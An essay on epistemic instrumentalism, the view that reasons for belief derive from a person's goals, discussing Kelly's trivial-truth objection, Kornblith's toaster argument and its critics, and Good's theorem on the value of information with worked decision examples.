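# Whether the norms of rational belief derive from our goals, and the objection from matters no one cares about

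## What it means for norms of belief to depend on goals

Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that people should believe what their evidence supports because doing so helps them get what they want. Its opponents think that evidence gives a person reason to believe something regardless of what that person wants.

The two sides part most clearly over small cases. Suppose that someone with no interest in Hubert Humphrey, the American vice president from 1965 to 1969, leafs through a magazine in a waiting room and learns from a careful-looking profile that Humphrey was an only child. Nothing this reader cares about turns on it. Even so, most people would say that the reader now has a reason to believe it, and that to believe in three Humphrey sisters instead would be a mistake of some kind. If the reason comes from the reader's goals, which goal is it? The philosopher Thomas Kelly used the claim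 about Humphrey, along with several others just as trivial, in a 2003 critique of instrumentalism, and writers on both sides still argue over cases like it. (The claim is also false: according to the LBJ Library's *Hubert Horatio Humphrey*, he was the second of four children. The example survives this. What matters is what the reader should believe on the strength of the profile, and good evidence can mislead.)

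### Reasons and goals

Kelly's critique starts from two definitions, which Selim Berker sets side by side in a course handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011). People show epistemic rationality when they believe what their evidence strongly supports and don't believe what it makes improbable. They show instrumental rationality when they take the means to their ends. The two can conflict. In *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, Kelly (2002) describes an athlete who would perform better if she were optimistic, but has overwhelming evidence that she will do badly. Kelly remarks that her rationality seems to be part of her problem, because if she goes by the evidence, her belief is epistemically rational but predictably gets in the way of what she wants.

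An epistemic reason is a consideration that bears on whether a proposition is true, and so counts for or against believing it. Evidence is the standard example. In *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, Worsnip imagines a conversation in July 2022 with someone who believes the pandemic will be completely over by the following summer. When asked what reason there is to believe this, the person starts to explain how comforting the belief is. Comfort may be a reason of some sort, but the person has misunderstood the question, which was about epistemic reasons.

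Instrumentalists and their opponents can agree that epistemic reasons exist, but they disagree about what makes something an epistemic reason. In a 2018 paper, Sharadin asks why facts about what is evidence for what give rise to facts about what we have reason to believe. Instrumentalists answer that epistemic reasons are hypothetical, meaning that they depend on a goal. In one of Kelly's examples, someone who wants to ask a question has a reason to raise their hand, which a person with no question to ask lacks. A categorical reason holds whatever one's goals are. Many people think moral reasons are categorical, so that a thief has a reason not to steal even if the thief doesn't care about it.

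Worsnip states the two positions most exactly. Instrumentalism holds that when someone epistemically ought to believe something, or has an epistemic reason to believe it, this is at least partly because believing it would serve that person's goals. Anti-instrumentalism holds that what someone epistemically ought to believe, or has an epistemic reason to believe, does not depend on that person's goals.

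Instrumentalism, so stated, allows that evidence can support a claim regardless of anyone's goals. The magazine profile supports the claim about Humphrey whether or not the reader cares. But whether this support gives the reader a reason to believe the claim depends on the reader's goals. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explicitly allows that someone can have evidence for a proposition and still have no reason to believe it, if they lack the goal of believing the truth about that matter.

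Anti-instrumentalism also does not imply that true beliefs are valuable in themselves. Worsnip warns against confusing the two views, since some reasons may not come from the value of anything. Someone can think that the reader has a reason to believe the profile and also think that the belief has no value.

The word "instrumental" is also ambiguous. Berker separates instrumental rationality, which concerns how a person's intentions fit together, from instrumental reason, which concerns what would actually achieve the end. A traveller who intends to catch a flight and wrongly believes that only a taxi will get her there in time is instrumentally irrational if she doesn't intend to take one. But she isn't going against instrumental reason, because the train would also get her there in time. Strictly, instrumental rationality governs intentions, and a belief isn't an intention. It could require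 a person who wants the truth about Humphrey to look him up, but it is unclear how it could require them to believe what they then found. Instrumentalism makes better sense as a claim about reasons, on which a goal gives a person a reason to believe something if believing it would serve that goal.

### What draws philosophers to the view

The best-known motive is the wish to fit epistemology into a scientific picture of the world. In 1969 the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that epistemologists stop trying to justify science from the outside and instead study how people get from sensory stimulation to beliefs about the world, which would make epistemology a branch of psychology. Jaegwon Kim objected that we can use psychology to describe how we form beliefs but not to determine which are justified, and that without justification there is no theory of knowledge.

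Quine, as quoted in Wrenn's *Epistemology as Engineering?* (2006), described normative epistemology as a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking", or more cautiously of prediction. Like other technologies, it borrows whatever science is useful. It uses mathematics to expose the gambler's fallacy (the idea that a run of reds makes black more likely), experimental psychology to expose perceptual illusions, and physics and neurology to justify discounting the testimony of psychics. The goal, truth or prediction, comes from outside epistemology. Once it is specified, how we should form our beliefs becomes a factual question about what achieves it.

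Engineers use physics, geology and meteorology together to work out which bridge designs are good for a given site, but which designs are good also depends on the bridge's purpose, since a good bridge for pedestrians is a bad one for lorries. Wrenn gives a better example from inside science, in which an experiment led to advice about how to find things out. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, but neuroscientists use it to draw conclusions about information processing, which is electrical. For years nobody had measured both at once. When Logothetis and colleagues did so in 2001, they found that blood flow correlated with the input to a brain area and the processing inside it, but not with the area's output. So researchers who want to know which areas are receiving or processing signals should use fMRI, and those who want to know which are sending signals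 should not.

All of this advice is hypothetical. Engineers can say how to build a bridge, but they can say whether it is worth building only by pointing to some further purpose. Wrenn distinguishes seven versions of the objection that scientific epistemology can't be normative, and finds that Quine's analogy on its own defeats the four that doubt whether science can yield evaluations, prescriptions or hypothetical norms. It doesn't defeat the demand for categorical norms, or the demand to show that truth is an end worth having. Quine seems to have thought that epistemology needed only hypothetical norms, but the analogy doesn't establish that, so philosophers who rely on the analogy have to argue for that claim separately.

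A second motive is simplicity. Most people accept that goals give reasons for action. If goals also give reasons for belief, a single account covers both, and there is no need for a special kind of reason that applies only to belief. The example of the athlete shows why this needs an argument. We ordinarily judge an action by its expected consequences and a belief by its evidence, so the instrumentalist has to explain how judging a belief by its evidence could really be a way of judging it by its expected consequences.

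Another motive for instrumentalism, which Berker's handout also lists, comes from moral philosophy. Some philosophers deny that there are categorical moral reasons, often because such reasons seem too strange to exist. Their critics reply that epistemic reasons are categorical too, and nobody wants to give those up. Instrumentalists can reject this reply because they hold that epistemic reasons are hypothetical.

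Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, thinks that one of the usual arguments for instrumentalism, the argument from naturalism, will persuade only those who already accept the view. Cowie argues instead from the usefulness of following the evidence. If evidence also gave us reasons unrelated to usefulness, it would be an awkward coincidence that the two kinds of reasons agree.

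### Which goal

So far "goals" has stood for anything a person might want. Worsnip sorts the candidates into three.

The first is a general goal of believing the truth and, usually, avoiding falsehood. Following the evidence is the best feasible means to it. *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010) collects several ways philosophers have stated this goal: to believe every truth and nothing else, to have true beliefs and no false ones right now, or to maximize truth and minimize falsity in a large body of beliefs over a long period. On another view, we have various epistemic goals, including knowledge and simplicity. According to the same paper, most epistemologists don't specify whether a believer must actually have the goal. Kelly thinks the believer must, because it can't be instrumentally rational for people to pursue ends they don't hold.

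The goal might be to learn the truth about a particular question, rather than truth in general. Worsnip's examples are wanting to find out whether there is intelligent life on other planets and wanting to know what time the café opens. Someone with such a goal has reason to follow the evidence on that question.

The goal might instead be a practical one, such as a long and healthy life or a cup of coffee. Following the evidence is an effective way to get true beliefs, which in turn help people predict what will happen and choose what to do. Some versions of the view count all of a person's goals together, both practical and epistemic.

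Whether the reader in the waiting room has a reason to believe the profile depends on which goals count. If the reader wants truth as such, believing the profile serves that goal, which gives the reader a reason to believe it. If the only goals that count are to answer particular questions, the reader has no such goal here, having never asked about Humphrey's siblings. If practical goals count, it isn't obvious that a correct belief about the siblings would help the reader achieve any of them, although some instrumentalists have looked for one.

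Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* sorts the same views into two broader groups, using Matthew Lockard's labels. In intellectualist instrumentalism, the norms of belief depend only on epistemic ends, such as believing truths and not believing falsehoods, so it includes the first two of Worsnip's options. In pragmatist instrumentalism, they depend on whatever ends a person has.

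### What the norms require and why they bind

Côté-Bouchard's main point is that "epistemic instrumentalism" names two theses that people tend to conflate. Norm-instrumentalism is about the content of epistemic norms, the rules that determine which beliefs count as rational or justified. It holds that these rules require, permit or favour taking the means to one's epistemic ends. Source-instrumentalism is about the authority of epistemic norms. It holds that we have reason to conform to them because, and only so far as, doing so is a means to our ends.

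Suppose a law applies only to adults. Whether an adult has any real reason to obey it is a separate question from whether it applies to them. According to norm-instrumentalism, a norm of belief applies only to people who have an epistemic end, much as the law applies only to adults. Source-instrumentalism is an answer to the other question, whether the people a norm applies to have any real reason to follow it.

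Either thesis can be true without the other. Someone might hold that the norms require us to take the means to truth, and that we should obey them because truth is good in itself, or because God commands it. Côté-Bouchard reads David Papineau as close to this view, on which the norms get their force from both moral and prudential value. Conversely, the norm might be "follow the evidence", with no mention of anyone's ends, while a person's reason to comply is that doing so will get them the reputation as a scientist that they want. Cowie and Sharadin both write about authority. Larry Laudan, an earlier defender of instrumentalism, moved between the two theses.

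The case of the reader in the waiting room therefore raises two questions. Does the rule about following evidence apply to a person who doesn't care about the answer? If it does, does that person have any reason to comply?

The distinction also limits which versions of instrumentalism can be combined. A norm-instrumentalist must be an intellectualist, because only epistemic ends make the norms epistemic rather than merely prudential, whereas a source-instrumentalist can appeal to any end. Côté-Bouchard also argues that naturalism and practical usefulness, two of the main motives for instrumentalism, support only the thesis about authority. If an epistemic norm says that we ought to take the means to truth, Kim can still ask where that "ought" comes from, and an account of what the norm requires doesn't explain that.

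### Having reason to believe truly and coming to do so

Both of these theses are normative, whereas the prediction that creatures with goals will come to have mostly true beliefs, or to follow their evidence, is descriptive. Quine made a claim of this second sort when he wrote that creatures whose inductions keep going wrong show a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before they can breed. If he is right, the animals now alive should be fairly good at induction, at least on matters that affected their ancestors' survival, but it doesn't follow that any of them has a reason to be good at it.

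The normative claim also does not entail the descriptive one. On the instrumentalist view, a smoker who wants to live to ninety has an excellent reason to believe the evidence about smoking, but may still not believe it.

People also form beliefs on evidence when doing so serves no apparent goal. Kelly points out that realising there is strong evidence for something typically leads people to believe it, whereas realising that the belief would be useful does not. Worsnip similarly observes that, given strong evidence for a trivial fact, people usually just find themselves believing it. The reader of the magazine will probably come away thinking that Humphrey was an only child. Worsnip grants that this psychological fact doesn't settle what anyone has reason to believe, though many philosophers think there must be some connection between the considerations that move us and those that count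 as good reasons.

The two claims are easiest to confuse where true belief is plainly useful. Hilary Kornblith has argued that true belief has instrumental value for people whatever they desire, which would give everyone a reason to care about how they form their beliefs. Whether they form them well depends on other things, such as their evolved tendencies and what they have learned.

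## The argument that true belief serves any desire

In *Epistemic Normativity*, Kornblith (1993) set out to find a norm of belief that applies to everyone but gets its force from desire. The paper starts from a gap in Quine's engineering analogy, which doesn't explain why truth should be the goal.

Kornblith rejects two quick answers. The first is that truth matters by definition, because calling a belief justified just means that it is good and that it came from a process that tends to produce truths. Stephen Stich had already attacked this idea in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He imagines a distant culture whose members reason differently from us, and whose words of praise for beliefs fit their methods as well as ours fit our own. Knowing what both sets of words mean wouldn't help most of us decide how to reason. The second answer is that all people share some particular goal that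 truth serves, which Kornblith doubts. When a referee suggested control over nature as such a goal, Kornblith replied that some people think the desire for it perverse.

What remains is the fact that everyone wants something or other. Kornblith argues that this is enough.

### Choosing a toaster

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone has desires.
2. To satisfy them, people have to compare the costs and benefits of the things they could do.
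3. The comparison goes wrong if the beliefs that feed into it are false.
4. So everyone has a reason to favour a cognitive system, meaning a set of ways of forming beliefs, that is effective at producing truths.

Kornblith's example is a choice between two toasters. The buyer has to work out the consequences of buying each one, decide how much each consequence matters, and calculate a total for each toaster. The totals show which toaster is the better one to buy if the buyer gets all of this right, but are useless otherwise. This holds whatever the buyer wants from a toaster.

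Now suppose that the buyer cares only about happiness, and has replaced a system that produces true beliefs with one that produces happiness. According to Kornblith, the new system will produce whatever beliefs the buyer would be happiest to hold about the consequences of buying each toaster, about their own values, and about which toaster is the better choice, whether or not those beliefs are true. So the buyer may well choose the toaster that makes them less happy.

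Kornblith offers the example in reply to Stich, who had proposed that people should judge cognitive systems much as they judge toasters. For each system, they should multiply the probability of each outcome by how much they value it, add up the results, and pick the system with the highest total. Stich had in mind values like health, happiness and the well-being of one's children, and doubted that many people value true belief for its own sake. Kornblith points out that following this procedure requires accurate beliefs. Someone who gave up a truth-producing system on Stich's advice could no longer check whether the new one was working, even by the standard of their own happiness.

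Kornblith concludes that we should keep the standards by which we judge our ways of forming beliefs separate from most of what we value. Stich's test can't do this, because it counts everything a person values. Kornblith thinks that if someone could secure world peace by believing something against the evidence, the belief would be worth having but epistemically improper, which is a contradiction on Stich's view.

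The resulting norms are hypothetical, but they apply to everyone, because everyone has some desires. Kornblith doesn't say that truth is all that matters in a cognitive system, since a perfectly accurate system that was too slow to keep up with events would have little value. Kornblith also doesn't rule out that truth is valuable in itself, but sees no way to give that idea substance.

### Why true beliefs help

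The third premise needs more support than an example, and one theory of what beliefs are seems to provide it. In 1927 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. He suggested that we could treat the chicken's belief that the caterpillars are poisonous as a pattern of behaviour that is useful exactly when they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this idea in 1990 into a theory called success semantics. In Whyte's version, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the actions it leads to will satisfy the desires behind them. For example, someone who wants coffee might walk to the corner café because they believe it is open. The café has to be open for that walk, and anything else they do because of the belief, to get them what they want, so that is what the belief is about.

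If success semantics is right, true beliefs help people get what they want because helping them do so is part of what makes a belief true. But a true belief guarantees success only when all the other beliefs behind the action are true too. Someone who walks to a café, rightly believing it is open, will be unable to buy anything if they are wrong in believing they have their wallet.

False beliefs can also bring success by luck. In *The Value of True Belief* (2011), another handout from the same course, Berker mentions a traveller who gets a flight time wrong and so misses a plane that crashes. This isn't much of a counterexample, as Berker notes, because a true belief about the danger would have saved the traveller too.

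Many true beliefs also have nothing to do with what a person is trying to achieve. Berker imagines someone whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in Harvard Yard, and can't see how a true belief about the continuum hypothesis, a question in set theory about the sizes of infinite sets, would help. The usual reply, which Côté-Bouchard describes, is that any true belief might one day serve as a premise in reasoning about how to achieve something. But that makes the belief only potentially useful. Robert Nozick was more careful than Kornblith, comparing truth to what the political philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which are useful for almost any purpose. Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, points out that if truth serves almost all purposes, the reason to follow the evidence is only almost universal.

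Success semantics also does not account for how bad a failure is. Every creature makes some errors, and which errors it makes may matter more than how many.

### When the less accurate method does better

Stich made this point in his 1990 book. An animal that infers danger from the slightest sign will have more false beliefs than a calmer one, but it may live longer. Berker's handout gives the familiar example of a rustle in the undergrowth that might be a predator.

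Suppose a forager has to sort 100 plants, 5 of which are poisonous, and eats whatever the sorting method classes as safe. Method A makes one error, calling a poisonous plant safe. Method B makes twenty errors, all of them false alarms about safe plants. If a poisoning counts as a loss of 1,000 and a missed meal as a loss of 1, the forager loses 1,000 with Method A, which is right about 99 plants, and only 20 with Method B, which is right about 80. B does better whenever a poisoning is worse than twenty missed meals. A forager who wants to stay alive therefore seems to have a reason to prefer the method that produces fewer truths.

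Kornblith's defenders have a good reply, which Kornblith hints at in a footnote that lets accurate probabilities take the place of truths. Method A goes wrong because it turns "probably safe" into "safe", so the forager can no longer take the remaining risk into account. Suppose 4 of the plants are obviously poisonous, 75 are obviously safe, and 21 look alike, of which 1 is poisonous. Method A calls all 21 safe, and Method B calls all 21 poisonous. A forager with accurate probabilities would instead give each of them a 1 in 21 chance of being poisonous. Eating one has an expected loss of 1,000/21, or about 48, while leaving it has an expected loss of 20/21, or a little under 1. So this forager leaves all 21 alone and loses 20, the same as with Method B.

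The advantage appears when the stakes change. Suppose the forager finds an antidote that cuts the cost of poisoning to 10, or that a famine raises the cost of a missed meal to 100. In both cases it becomes better to eat the lookalikes, and the losses are as follows:

| | Original stakes | With the antidote | In the famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Method B | 20 | 20 | 2,000 |
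| Accurate probabilities, stakes weighed separately | 20 | 10 | 1,000 |

The forager with accurate probabilities does at least as well as the better of the two methods every time. Someone could match this by switching between A and B as the stakes changed, but to know when to switch they would need the probabilities anyway. The same belief may also have to serve a completely different purpose. If the forager wants to poison some rats, Method B will pick out 25 plants, and 20 of them will be harmless. (An agent who weighs probabilities and stakes in this way also never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967.)

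This seems to answer the plant example, though it weakens Kornblith's argument somewhat. It supports having accurate probabilities, and Method A still shows that having more true beliefs isn't always better. It also assumes that the forager can keep track of the probabilities and do the calculation for each plant. For an animal with a small brain, whose stakes never change much, a built-in bias might work just as well and take less effort. Kornblith has already allowed that speed matters, so the argument can accommodate this, but then its recommendation for a given creature depends on what that creature can do.

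Weighing the stakes separately doesn't help when the benefit comes from having the belief rather than from acting on it. Berker cites evidence that most people think they are better drivers than average, healthier than average, and less annoying than average when they use a mobile phone. One plausible explanation is that thinking so does them good. Similarly, Kelly's athlete would perform better if she were optimistic, but she can't get that benefit by assigning an accurate low probability to success and then reflecting on how much she wants to win.

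### Accuracy only where it pays

These cases suggest a more serious rival to Kornblith's truth-producing system: one that gives a person accurate beliefs about plants and toasters, but whatever beliefs are most helpful about their own driving. McGrath argues in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* that nothing in the toaster argument rules this out.

Kornblith assumed that a system designed to serve our other values would produce mostly false beliefs. He meant this to be fair to Stich, whose proposal would be uninteresting if it recommended the same beliefs as everyone else's. McGrath thinks that a defender of Stich shouldn't accept the assumption. False beliefs about oncoming cars and steep drops are bad for almost anyone, so a system that served our values would produce true beliefs about them. But on politics, religion and their own merits, people may do better by agreeing with the leaders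 of their culture, whether or not those leaders are right. Some instrumentalists concede part of this. In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) says that people can ignore the evidence on politics or religion with little apparent harm, but not the evidence on whether there are cars on the road.

Berker makes a similar objection to the toaster example itself. Owning a bad toaster makes people unhappy, so a system designed to produce happiness would account for this when forming a belief about which toaster to buy. It would then produce either the same belief as the truth-producing system or one that made the buyer happier overall. This objection looks right, because Kornblith's example works only against a system that produces whatever is pleasant to believe at the time, and Stich had proposed judging systems by their total expected consequences.

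So Kornblith has given everyone a reason to want true beliefs, without showing that it is stronger than their reason to want a selective system. McGrath suggests a way for Kornblith to respond, drawn from the debate over rule utilitarianism, which judges actions by whether they follow the rules that would produce the most good. People can't reliably follow the rule "always do whatever is best", so it isn't a real option, however good it sounds. Perhaps "be accurate only where accuracy helps" isn't a real option either. To follow it on purpose, a person would need accurate beliefs about where accuracy helps, and getting them might involve finding out things the person would be better off not knowing. Willoughby adds that people who get into the habit of ignoring the evidence may be unable to follow it when a lot depends on it.

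McGrath treats this as an empirical question about which ways of forming beliefs are available to people, and leaves it open. There is some reason to think selective systems are possible, because nobody has to adopt them deliberately. For example, drivers who overrate their own skill presumably still notice red lights. If evolution or upbringing has already given people a mixture of accurate and comforting beliefs that serves them well, Kornblith's argument gives them no clear reason to give up the comforting ones.

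### From a general reason to a particular belief

McGrath's other criticism is that Kornblith moves between the question of why we should care about having true beliefs in general and the different question of why a particular piece of evidence is a reason for a particular belief. This criticism would apply even if a truth-producing system were the best one for everybody.

McGrath gives the example of believing that the cat is outside and then hearing a spouse remark how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf. The remark is a powerful reason to give up the belief. To explain this, Kornblith's argument must show how the general reason to have true beliefs produces a reason to drop this one.

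A general reason to do something can sometimes give a person a reason to do it in a particular case, even when little or nothing is at stake in that case. McGrath describes a parking space in a hollowed-out old town in Kansas, where parking would be illegal but would harm nobody. If the law still gives a driver a reason not to park there, that is only because the driver has a reason to care about obeying the law in general. Similarly, someone with a reason to wear a seatbelt whenever they are in a moving car seems to have at least some reason to wear it while moving the car from the driveway to the quiet street outside.

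But that reason is weak. If the belt were uncomfortable that day, the discomfort might outweigh it. The wife's remark about the cat is a stronger reason, and evidence that rules out a proposition is plausibly a conclusive reason not to believe it. The two reasons also differ in kind. A driver explaining why they wore a seatbelt for a few yards will naturally mention their policy of always wearing one. Someone explaining why they stopped believing that the cat was outside will mention the remark, and it would be odd for them to bring up the benefits of having true beliefs. McGrath compares evidence to the reason for wearing a seatbelt on the busy motorway from Philadelphia to New York, where the danger is actually present.

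Instrumentalists could instead start from a more specific goal. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen and Mattias Skipper derive the reason to believe a proposition from a reason to have a true belief about that question. McGrath accepts that this explains why stronger evidence gives a stronger reason. But on their account, caring more about the question would also strengthen the reason, so someone with weak evidence and a strong interest could have as much reason to believe as someone with excellent evidence and a mild interest. That seems wrong, since a strong desire to know the answer doesn't make up for poor evidence.

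Other instrumentalists, including Kornblith on one reading, hold that a generally useful rule gives people a reason to follow it every time. McGrath's comparison also challenges this view, because the policy of wearing a seatbelt is generally useful but gives only a weak reason to wear one in the driveway.

### The argument from coincidence

Instrumentalists can accept that Kornblith's argument has these gaps and still use its main observation, that following the evidence is generally very useful. Cowie uses this observation against instrumentalism's opponents.

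Most anti-instrumentalists accept that following the evidence is useful, but they take it as a basic fact, with no further explanation, that evidence gives people reasons to believe things. There are endless ways to form beliefs, including wishful thinking and reading tea leaves. On this view, the one we have a basic reason to use also happens to be the one that helps us get what we want. In a passage that Côté-Bouchard quotes, Cowie calls this "a very striking coincidence" and says that anti-instrumentalists owe an explanation of it. Instrumentalists don't face the problem, since they think the reason comes from the usefulness. The argument needs only a general match between evidence and usefulness, so an occasional useless true belief doesn't refute it.

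The best response is that truth explains why rational beliefs and useful beliefs tend to match. Evidence for a proposition makes it more likely to be true, and actions tend to succeed when they are based on true beliefs, so following the evidence is generally useful. Believing something also means taking it to be true, so any evidence that it is true counts in favour of believing it. If both claims hold, we should expect rational beliefs to be generally useful.

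Cowie could still ask why it matters what counts in favour of a belief in this sense, if not because true beliefs are useful. Worsnip's comparison with fear helps here. If a tiger is about to pounce, its size and bared teeth are good reasons to be afraid. It is also generally useful to fear dangerous things. But suppose tigers can smell fear and are more likely to attack people who feel it. Then being afraid would do a person no good, yet the bared teeth would still be a reason to be afraid. The general usefulness of fear explains why animals have it at all, but it doesn't make a particular tiger worth fearing. In the same way, usefulness may explain why there are creatures whose beliefs respond to evidence, but the evidence itself gives them reason to believe one thing rather than another.

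The match is also imperfect, and the exceptions support Cowie's opponents. Under the original stakes, it would be useful for the forager to believe that each of the 21 lookalikes is poisonous, at least if the forager can't weigh risks in any other way. But the chance that any one of them is poisonous is less than 5 per cent, which nobody would call good evidence. When usefulness and evidence conflict like this, we judge what there is epistemic reason to believe by the evidence.

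This response does not explain why evidence gives us reasons at all. But Worsnip points out that instrumentalists also rely on an unexplained principle of the same form, that people have a strong reason to believe something when believing it would further their goals. Berker likewise complains that Kornblith assumes without explanation that people have reason to take the means to their ends. Cowie can reply that instrumentalists need only one such principle, whereas their opponents need one for evidence and another for usefulness. That is true of opponents who think usefulness gives people reasons to believe things. Others think it only gives people reasons to act, for instance by trying to bring themselves to have a useful belief, and they too need just one principle about reasons for belief.

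## What decision theory proves about the value of information

How much an accurate belief is worth to someone depends on what they are about to do. Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information as the expected utility of choosing after seeing it minus the expected utility of choosing now. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never has negative value for an agent who handles probabilities and utilities in the standard way. Its value is often zero, though, and this happens exactly when one option would be at least as good as any other whatever the evidence turned out to be.

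### Good's theorem

Good was responding to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier, described in Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). Someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. They know that the champion jockey will ride it, and they know many other facts about the race. Eclipse has one probability of winning given the fact about the jockey alone, and another given everything the bettor knows. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct, since each describes how some evidence bears on a hypothesis. Ayer asked why anyone would then prefer to bet on the basis of the second.

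Good answered that the bettor can expect to do at least as well by using more evidence. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already published a version of this result in 1931, and Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a two-page note he wrote in the 1920s and left unpublished, contains another.

The theorem concerns an agent who has a probability *P(s)* for each possible state of the world *s*, and a utility *u(a, s)* for doing each available act *a* in that state. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities. So choosing now is worth

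$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Suppose the agent can first learn which of several results is true, where exactly one of them must be. The agent updates by conditionalisation, which means that after learning a result *e*, their new probability for *s* is their old probability for *s* given *e*. They then choose the best act by the new probabilities. Beforehand, looking first is worth

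$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a,s)$$

The value of the information is the second quantity minus the first.

To see why it can't be negative, call the act that looks best now *a\**. Whatever the result, *a\** will still be available, so the agent will choose either *a\** or something that looks at least as good by the new probabilities. Looking first is therefore worth at least as much as looking and then doing *a\** regardless. Looking and then doing *a\** regardless is worth exactly as much as doing *a\** now, because the agent's possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, average out to the present ones. So looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now.

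The same steps show that the two are equal exactly when *a\** would still be a best choice after every result that has any chance of occurring. If some such result would make another act better than *a\**, the agent expects to gain by looking. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) contains a formal proof of this condition.

### An umbrella and three forecasts

Suppose someone is about to go for a walk and the chance of rain is 0.4. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Without a forecast, the walker leaves the umbrella at home.

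With a free and perfect forecast, the walker would leave the umbrella on dry days, for a utility of 10, and take it on wet ones, for 5. The expected utility is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, compared with 6 without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 2. A weaker forecast might lower the walker's probability of rain to 0.3, with probability one third, or raise it to 0.45, with probability two thirds. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 7 or 5.5, both more than the 5 from taking it. So the walker leaves it whatever the forecast, and the expected utility is 7/3 + 11/3 = 6, the same as without the forecast.

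| Forecast | Chance of rain afterwards | Expected utility | Value of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 6 | – |
| Weak | 0.3 or 0.45 | 6 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.2 or 0.6, equally likely | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Perfect | 0 or 1 | 8 | 2 |

The weak forecast makes the walker better informed about the weather, which they care about. But it has no value, because the walker should take the umbrella only if the chance of rain is above 0.5, and the forecast never raises it that high.

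On a graph with the chance of rain along the bottom, the line for the walker's best expected utility slopes down from 10 to 5 at a chance of 0.5, then runs flat. A forecast replaces the point at 0.4 with two or more points on the line whose chances of rain average 0.4. The forecast's value is the distance from the line at 0.4 up to the average height of these points. This is zero if they all lie on the sloping part and positive if they lie on both sides of the bend. Lines like this one can only bend upward, because each act contributes a straight line and the agent always takes the highest. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses this property, called convexity, to show that the value can't be negative.

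Ramsey's proof also relies on convexity, but he assumed that the agent can adjust their action by small degrees, so that the best action shifts a little with every shift in probability. The line then curves everywhere, and any evidence that bears on the question has some value. The weak forecast, worthless to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, might be worth something to someone deciding how far to walk.

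Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* explains the gain in terms of plans. Without a forecast, the walker can either take the umbrella or leave it. With a forecast, the walker can also take it only if rain is forecast, or only if it isn't. If the forecast is perfect, these four plans have expected utilities of 5, 6, 8 and 3, in that order. The first two plans are still available, so adding the other two can't lower the highest expected utility the walker can get.

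This suggests that the walker benefits from having their action depend on the weather. A belief is one way to achieve that, but there are others. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine programming a computer to choose which way to bet based on a fact that the bettor never learns. Similarly, if a hotel porter hands out umbrellas only when it rains, and relying on the porter is no more trouble than carrying an umbrella in the rain, a guest can expect 8 without knowing anything about the weather, so even the perfect forecast is worth nothing to them.

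### True information that does harm, and information that does nothing

The guarantee is about expectations, so it doesn't rule out bad luck. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example in which someone thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out now has an expected utility of 10, so they go out, find that it is windy, and get 6, which is 2 less than they would have got by staying in. The theorem implies that they could not have expected this loss before they learned that it wasn't raining.

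With that qualification, Good's theorem is a precise version of the idea behind Kornblith's toaster argument, and like that argument, it holds whatever the agent wants. But the value of information depends on the choice the agent faces, and it is positive only if some possible result would change which act is best.

Learning whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child is worth exactly 0 to the reader in the waiting room, because it doesn't change the probability of anything that matters to the reader's choices, and so doesn't change which act is best. It might be worth a little if the reader could one day face a choice that depended on it. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when agents are unsure which decision they will face, provided they also take account of what they learn from facing it. Suppose there is one chance in a million of a quiz question about Humphrey's siblings, and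 that having read the profile would raise the reader's expected winnings by 10 if it came up. The profile is then worth 0.00001, and the time spent reading it is probably worth more than that. A reader who enjoyed knowing such facts would have to add that pleasure to the calculation.

### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that the evidence is free. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) point out that it almost never is, since gathering and processing it takes time and energy. We can easily account for these costs by subtracting them. A walker who had to pay 3 for the perfect forecast would do better without it.

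Good's theorem also assumes that beliefs affect how well things go only through what we choose. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would prefer the novel. If they find out who the villain is before they choose, the novel will be no fun and they will settle for the biography, so they are better off not finding out, even for free. Kelly's athlete, who performs worse if her beliefs about her chances are accurate, is another exception. These exceptions matter for instrumentalism because Kornblith's critics had asked why people shouldn't keep their comforting beliefs and be accurate about everything else. Good's theorem can't be used to answer them, because comforting beliefs affect us directly.

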